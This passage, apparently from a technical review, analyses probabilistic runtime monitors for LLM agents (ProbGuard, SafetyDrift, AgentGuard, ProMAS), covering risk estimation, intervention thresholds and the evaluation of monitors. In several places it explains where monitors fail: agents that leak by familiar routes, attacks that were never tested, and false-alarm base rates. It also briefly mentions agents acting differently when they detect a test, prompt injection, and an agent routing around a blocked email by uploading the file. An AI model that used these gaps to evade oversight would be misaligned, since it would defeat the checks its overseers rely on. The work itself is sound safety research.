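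Improbable runs can give an earlier warning. TriCEGAR raises an alert when a run is unlikely under the learned model. It gives unseen moves a probability of zero, so the first move from W to U would trigger an alert immediately. Koohestani and co-authors tested it on 1,000 artificial sequences of file operations with anomalies added. It detected unusual lengths and unusual proportions of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms for the proportions. Low likelihood indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may be harmless, and an agent that leaks by a familiar route would not trigger the alert.

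### Updating the chain during use

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) combines re-estimation with model checking in one program. It observes an agent's inputs and outputs, translates them into moves between states that the developer has defined, and updates the transition frequencies. The Storm model checker recalculates the probabilities of success or failure at intervals, and the program can send an alert when one crosses a threshold. Koohestani applied the published version, a proof of concept, to RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs.

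The argument for AgentGuard is that a proof completed before release may no longer hold once the agent is in use. But its description includes no rule for discounting old counts. If the frequencies cover the whole history, the estimate will lag behind a change, as the 20% estimate did above. To avoid this, the program would need to count only recent steps, give older steps less weight, or keep separate counts for each version. Koohestani also acknowledges that run-time checking cannot prove anything about paths the agent has not taken.

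A model checker run during use can still rely on an outdated chain. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes taking a model built at design time, setting its initial state to the system's current state, and checking prepared queries against it. This saves computation because building the model usually takes most of the computing effort. The result accounts for the agent's current state but still uses the transition probabilities set at design time.

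Updating also works only when the probabilities change slowly enough. *Optimal by Design* (2020) distinguishes systems whose probabilities change over hours or days from those that change within minutes or seconds, and predicts that its run-time method will work only for the slower kind. An agent that completes 100 runs a day enters D about 40 times. If a faulty tool made the agent riskier for an hour, only one or two of the affected runs would pass through D.

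### Tests and real use

SafetyDrift's runs took place in simulated environments, which Dhodapkar and Pishori name as a limit on how far their results apply. A test environment may contain a few dozen files where a real company has millions. A language model may also act differently if something reveals that the environment is a test. Testers sometimes switch off filters or approval steps to see what the agent does without them, so the resulting chain describes a system that customers will not use.

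Developers can check for such differences by running the same tasks in both settings, with the same safeguards. If 80% of runs enter D in one setting and 40% in the other, about 20 runs in each would usually reveal the difference. Detecting a difference between a 6% and a 12% leak rate would take about 350 runs in each. Developers can therefore confirm that the agent's ordinary behaviour matches much more easily than they can confirm that its leaks do. If safeguards differ, the analyst should count the moves separately for each configuration, as with the monitor's controls.

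Logs may also differ from later use in how many attacks they contain. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A log of ordinary work may contain no attacks, which leaves no examples to reweight. Even a log with some attacks gives a poor estimate of how common they will be, because attackers repeat the attacks that succeed.

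### Leaving some choices open

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) avoids the need to guess how often attacks will occur. In each state, someone or something chooses an action a, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The model assigns no probability to the choice itself. A rule that makes every choice is a *scheduler*, and once we fix one, the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain. The highest risk under any scheduler satisfies

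r_max(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · r_max(s′),

with the same values as before for unsafe and safe end states. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest risk. Mao and colleagues argue for leaving the environment's choices open when a system has to satisfy its requirements in every potential environment. An MDP meets a limit such as "the risk is below 5%" only if every scheduler keeps the risk below 5%.

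For the invented agent, suppose the material it reads in D can be ordinary or contain an attack. The ordinary row comes from the log, and the attack row from runs in which testers played the attacker:

| Material in D | to D | to F | to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Attack | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the attacker acts at every step in D, the risk from D is 0.50/0.60, or 83%, and the risk for a new run is 33%. Without attacks, these risks are 15% and 6%. If the attacker can act only once per run, the maximum risks are 56% from D and 22% for a new run, but the state would have to include whether the attacker has already acted.

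A chain that assumes constant attacks on 1% of runs would give an overall risk of 6.3%. That figure is useful for planning if the 1% is reliable, but it becomes wrong as soon as attackers target the agent more often. The MDP is safer when an opponent makes the choice, or when the developers do not know how often each option will occur in use. When those frequencies are known and stable, the MDP discards them and can produce a range of risk too wide to act on.

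The estimated risk depends on which choices the model leaves open, and AgentGuard and TriCEGAR leave open the agent's choice of tool. Suppose that 20 of the 160 moves from D used the email tool, of which six leaked and 14 ended safely, and that no other tool ever leaked. The actual agent's risk from D is 15%, but an agent that always chose email would have a 30% risk, and one that never did would have none.

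Koohestani and colleagues suggest a warning when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold, which happens only when failure is likely even with the best possible choice of tools. In this example, the minimum is zero, so the warning would never sound. A cautious monitor should use the maximum probability instead.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption, that the errors of different components are independent. It calculates an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation that holds however those errors are correlated. For example, if two detectors each miss 10% of personal data, both miss the same 1% if their errors are independent, but the same 10% if they fail on the same messages. The limit still depends on each detector's miss rate, which must be measured on data like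 those the agent handles in use.

Learning an MDP requires data for every choice in every state. Mao and colleagues' learning method requires a scheduler that keeps trying every input, which seldom happens in normal use. TriCEGAR treats unobserved moves as absent, so the limits it computes cover only behaviour in the log. In the invented example, the 83% is the maximum over ordinary material and the attacks that the testers tried, and a more effective attack could produce a higher figure.

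## Acting on the estimate while the agent runs

A run-time monitor uses the calculated risks to decide when to interrupt an agent. The developers calculate the risk from every state beforehand and store the results in a table. During a run, the monitor repeats four steps:

1. Work out the state from the agent's latest action, or from the action it is about to take.
2. Look up the stored risk for that state, either for the rest of the run or for the next few steps.
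3. Compare the risk with the warning threshold.
4. Intervene if the risk is above the threshold, and otherwise let the agent continue.

The monitor can halt the run, ask a person to approve the next action, or *re-prompt* the agent by adding a warning to the text it reads before choosing an action. ProbGuard's warning, which the agent can ignore, includes the safety rule at stake, the current state, and the transition that makes a violation likely, with its probability.

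With a threshold of 10%, a monitor for the invented agent would do nothing in W, where the risk is 6%, and intervene as soon as the agent enters D, where it is 15%. Halting there would have prevented all six leaks in the log, but it would also have stopped 34 runs that finished safely.

SafetyDrift's monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. If such a monitor can detect a harmful email, it can block that email without predicting it. Prediction helps when intervening at the last step would be too late, as with a car that needs several seconds to brake, or when the monitor can't detect the harmful step.

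### Setting the threshold from costs

Let c_V be the cost of a violation and c_F the cost of halting a run that would have finished safely. If the predicted risk is p, letting the run continue costs p · c_V on average, and halting it costs (1 − p) · c_F. Halting is cheaper when

p > c_F / (c_F + c_V).

If a leak costs 20 times as much as a lost run, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

Applied to the invented agent, this threshold would halt every run before its first step, because the risk in W is already 6%. The formula compares halting now with never halting, but a monitor can also wait. Counted in lost runs, 100 runs cost 120 if the monitor never halts, 94 if it halts them all at the start, and 34 if it halts those that enter D. The lowest expected cost from a state, V(s), takes the option of waiting into account:

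V(s) = min{(1 − r(s)) · c_F, Σ P(s, s′) · V(s′)}, with V(F) = 0 and V(U) = c_V.

In D, halting has an expected loss of 0.85, and allowing one more step before halting has an expected loss of 1.39, so the monitor should halt. In W, the expected loss is 0.94 for halting and 0.34 for continuing, because most runs never reach D.

The right decision also depends on how precisely the risk can be estimated from the log. At an estimated risk of 15%, halting in D is worthwhile if a leak is more than 5.7 times as bad as a lost run. The 95% interval for that risk runs from 5.7% to 29.8%, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 16.5. If a leak is 20 times as bad as a lost run, halting is worthwhile throughout the interval, but at 5 times as bad, the log has too little data to show whether it is.

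Halting always prevents the violation and always loses the task. Other interventions do each of these only some of the time. Suppose an intervention saves a share g of the runs that were heading for a violation and spoils a share d of those that were heading for a safe finish. It is worthwhile when

p > d · c_F / (g · c_V + d · c_F).

Asking a person adds the cost of the person's time. The reviewer in the earlier example looks at all 40 runs that enter D and stops eight, including four of the six that would leak. If each review costs a tenth of a lost run, 100 runs cost:

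| Cost of one leak | No monitor | Review in D | Halt in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 34 |
| 5 | 30 | 18 | 34 |
| 10 | 60 | 28 | 34 |
| 20 | 120 | 48 | 34 |

Review is the best option when a leak is between 2 and 13 times as bad as a lost run. Above that, halting is better, because the two leaks that the reviewer misses outweigh the extra runs that halting loses.

Reviewers also become less reliable as they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews a day, this reviewer would miss about 6% of the leaks if the invented agent made 100 runs a day, and over a third if it made 200. In Turan's test on 125 coding-agent actions, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the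 dangerous ones, compared with 42% when only 64% of the actions were sent. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation supports limiting the number of requests but doesn't establish what the limit should be.

### Halting and re-prompting in ProbGuard's household tests

Wang and colleagues tested halting at four thresholds and re-prompting at the strictest one. The table gives each threshold as a predicted probability of violation:

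| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| Halt | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 21.9% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 37.5% |
| Halt | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74.5% |
| Halt | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87.0% |
| Re-prompt | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38.2% |

The last column is the remainder, assuming that no run was both unsafe and complete. This fits the first row, where the two shares add up to 100%.

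Strict halting avoids most violations by stopping most runs. A monitor that stopped runs at random would have to stop about 94% of them to bring the unsafe share down to 2.6%, and only 3.8% would then complete their task. With ProbGuard, 10.42% complete it, which is clearly better, so its chain helps to pick out risky runs. But it stops more than four in five of the runs that would have succeeded.

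Re-prompting gave fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting at the 50% threshold. Compared with strict halting, it completed 37 more tasks per 100 runs and allowed 11 more violations, so strict halting is better only if a violation is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an unfinished task. The warnings seldom turned a violation into a success, though. They reduced violations by 27 percentage points, but they also reduced completions by 12 points and raised the share of runs with neither a violation nor a completed task to 38%. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model may respond differently to a warning.

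The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) repeats these results but gives the completion rate under re-prompting as 80.4%. The agent completed 47.74% of its tasks under re-prompting, and 80.4% is that rate as a share of the original 59.38%.

### Accurate predictions and harmful interventions

An intervention can do harm even when the prediction behind it is good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The model reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again or added a warning.

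On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. An agent based on GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 percentage points, depending on the intervention. On ALFWorld, a household simulation in which the agents failed most tasks, the largest gain in success rate was from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The researchers explain the difference using g, the share of failing runs that intervening rescues, and d, the share of successful runs that it spoils. If rescuing a run and spoiling one count equally, intervening helps only when the failure rate p exceeds d/(g + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, g was about 12% and d about 56%, so p had to exceed 82%. It was 89%, and the success rate rose by 0.893 · 0.12 − 0.107 · 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points. Only about one task in ten succeeded without intervention, so the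 estimate of d is based on just a few tasks.

Much of the harm came from the interruption itself. On HotPotQA, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% when the predictor chose when to interrupt it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random steps. Nearly all the runs that failed because of an interruption had been interrupted in their first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

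These experiments measured task success. For safety, a high rate of spoiled runs may be acceptable, because a violation can be far worse than an unfinished task. If a violation is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls from 82% to 19% with ALFWorld's values of g and d. This assumes that a spoiled run only leaves the task unfinished. If interrupting a safe run can cause a violation, the threshold has to be higher.

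### Warning time and false alarms in driving

For driving, Wang and colleagues measured how long before a violation ProbGuard first raised an alarm. They used seven scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision, and separate safe runs to count false alarms:

| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median | Longest | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
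| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 30% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that flagged every safe case. A monitor that sounds an alarm at the start of every drive would give at least as long a warning and match the reported detection rate of 100%, because neither measure counts false alarms.

At the setting that produced no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One came only 0.01 seconds before, but a single check by the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds, so the car would have broken the rule before the check finished. The safe runs covered only six scenarios. If these count as six independent trials, the absence of false alarms rules out only false-alarm rates above 39%.

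In experiments, ProbGuard usually warned earlier than REDriver, a monitor that measures how close speeds and distances are to breaking a rule. The comparison used the thresholds from REDriver's original publication and did not match the two monitors' false-alarm rates, so ProbGuard's earlier warnings may partly reflect a more sensitive setting.

### SafetyDrift and the task category

Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted SafetyDrift's chains to 285 of their 357 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72, of which 38 ended in a violation:

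| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. The 95% intervals are 83% to 99% for its detection rate and 5% to 27% for its false alarm rate.

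The monitor uses a separate chain for each task category, and the category alone may explain the result. The five-step risks given earlier are at least 56% for data handling and for research and communication, and below 5% for the other two categories. At the 40% to 50% thresholds the researchers consider favourable, the monitor flags essentially every run in the first two categories and no others.

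A rule that does the same without looking at the agent's actions would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full log (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The split between fitting and testing preserved the proportions of categories and outcomes, so about 20 of the 38 test violations would come from communication, 16 from data handling and one from each of the other categories. Four of the 34 safe test runs would come from data handling. The rule would then detect 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), exactly matching SafetyDrift's score.

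This is a reconstruction, because the researchers don't list the test runs by category. It would also explain why their second-order monitor scored exactly the same as the first-order one. If it is right, the chain determined when the alarm sounded but did not help separate safe runs from unsafe ones within a category. The simple rule could have sounded the alarm before the first step.

The comparison with language models is also uneven. SafetyDrift had each category's violation record, while the language models had no such record and were given a different task, which was to classify whether the current action was a violation.

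The 72 test runs also probably came from tasks that had other runs in the fitting data. Each task had about nine runs, assigned at random, so the chance that a test run had no other run of its task in the fitting data was about three in a million. The result is therefore weak evidence about new tasks, especially since each category's violation rate comes from only ten tasks.

SafetyDrift may save less time than its reported speed implies, because it calls a language model to classify the 15% of steps that its fixed rules can't handle. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that it is more than 60,000 times faster than a language model, which took 588 milliseconds per step. If those calls take as long, SafetyDrift's average delay is about 88 milliseconds per step, which would still be about 85% shorter.

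### Forecasting errors with ProMAS

ProMAS applies transition counts to groups of agents that solve a problem together. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProMAS*, use it to find the step at which the group's reasoning first goes wrong. A language model turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, and the change in those numbers from one step to the next describes what the step contributed. ProMAS sorts these changes into clusters and counts how often one cluster follows another in failed and successful runs. The failure score for moving from cluster i to cluster j is

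λᵢⱼ = (failed count + ε) / (failed count + successful count + β),

where ε and β are smoothing constants. Before each step, a small neural network predicts which clusters are likely to come next, and ProMAS averages their scores. It raises an alarm if the average is very high, or if it is fairly high and has just jumped. In the researchers' tests, requiring a jump worked better than a fixed threshold, because risk also drifts upwards in sound conversations.

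On Who&When, a benchmark of failed conversations with the first error marked, ProMAS identified the step containing that error in 22.97% of cases after reading 27% of the conversation on average. MASC, which judges each step once it is complete, scored 21.62% after reading 42%. AgenTracer, which reads the whole conversation after it ends, scored 31.89%, and guessing scored 14.36%.

ProMAS's lead over MASC is tiny. The published percentages fit a test set of 148 conversations, of which ProMAS got 34 right and MASC 32. Another table in the same paper gives ProMAS a lower score on the hand-written conversations, 14.89% instead of 19.14%, which would erase the lead. Every conversation in the benchmark contains an error, so the test also can't show how often ProMAS would interrupt a successful group of agents. And ProMAS targets faulty reasoning, which may not lead to a safety violation.

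Independent tests of these monitors would be stronger evidence than their developers' own. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports an independent test of ProbGuard, but the rebuilt version it used predicted task failure without handwritten safety conditions, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the household results.

### How to test a monitor

A monitor's alarms become less reliable as violations become rarer. More than half of SafetyDrift's test runs ended in a violation. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 10,000 runs would produce:

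| Share of runs with a violation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (as tested) | 5,000 | 556 | 90% |
| 6% | 568 | 1,106 | 34% |
| 1% | 95 | 1,165 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,175 | 0.8% |

The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The category rule would flag about 1% of safe runs if 90% of the work were debugging and system administration, but 48% if 90% of it were data handling and communication. A test should therefore use the mix of tasks expected in deployment or report the rate for each category.

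A high failure rate can make a useless monitor look good. *Automata from Agent Traces* tested a monitor on coding runs of which 84.3% failed. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914. Every evaluation should include simple baselines, such as flagging every run, raising random alarms at the monitor's rate, and using a rule based on task category.

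If an alarm halts the agent, false alarms should be measured per run. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per tool call flagged at least one call in 59% of runs. A stricter threshold, set per run, caught only 26% of leaking runs at or before their first leak. The invented monitor raises a false alarm in 34 of 94 safe runs, or 36%, because it goes off whenever a run enters D.

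A threshold set by weighing false alarms against missed violations also requires calibrated probabilities, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee them. For one of the agents that Vasudev and colleagues tested, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.98, but its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.245 on average. A standard correction reduced the gap to 0.136. An error of that size matters little if the monitor only ranks runs by risk, but it could easily put a run on the wrong side of a 5% or 10% threshold.

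Vasudev and colleagues also held back whole tasks, which is necessary for testing on new ones. They used 158 tasks for training, 19 for validation and 21 for testing. Warning times can be compared only at equal false-alarm rates. The shortest warnings matter most, because an average of ten seconds is little use if a third of the warnings leave no time to brake.

### Predictions after an intervention

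The chain predicts what the agent will do if nobody intervenes. Once a monitor halts every run that enters D, the logs no longer show what the agent would have done next, so they can't be used to test that prediction or to tell correct alarms from false ones.

Re-prompting also changes the agent's behaviour. A warning adds text to the agent's history, but the agent's label is still D and the table still gives a risk of 15%. Because D records what the agent has read, nothing the agent does can lower the estimate until the run ends. Agents that enter D spend four steps there on average, so a monitor that re-prompts at every step would send each of them about four warnings, even if they followed the first.

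The developers can fix this by adding a state for "sensitive data read, warning given" and estimating its transition probabilities from runs with warnings. If two of 40 warned runs leak, the estimated risk after a warning is 5%, and the estimated risk of a new run falls from 6% to 2%. But the 95% confidence interval for the risk after a warning is 0.6% to 16.9%, so the developers can't yet conclude from these runs that warnings work.

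Testing a monitor on recorded runs avoids the problem because the agent cannot react. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this for comparing monitors, because each one receives exactly the same behaviour. SafetyDrift also used recorded runs. Its monitor flagged 94.7% of violations, but the test did not measure how many of them an intervention would have prevented.

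The agent's reaction can undo some of the benefit of intervening. For example, an agent that can't send an email may upload the file instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* argues that blocking every violation drives agents towards other unsafe actions and that warnings avoid this. In ProbGuard's tests, however, warnings left more than five times as many unsafe runs as strict halting did. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also suggests combining early warnings for moderate risks with hard blocks for severe violations that are nearly certain. For the invented agent, that would mean warning it when it enters D and blocking any email that contains customer data.

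Only a live comparison can measure the monitor's whole effect. The developers can let the monitor intervene in a random half of the runs, in a sandbox if the harm is serious, and count violations, completed tasks and unfinished tasks in both halves. Detecting a fall in the leak rate from 6% to 3% would take about 750 runs in each half. In the half without interventions, the monitor can still record its alarms, and the developers can use the outcomes of those runs to check its calibration.
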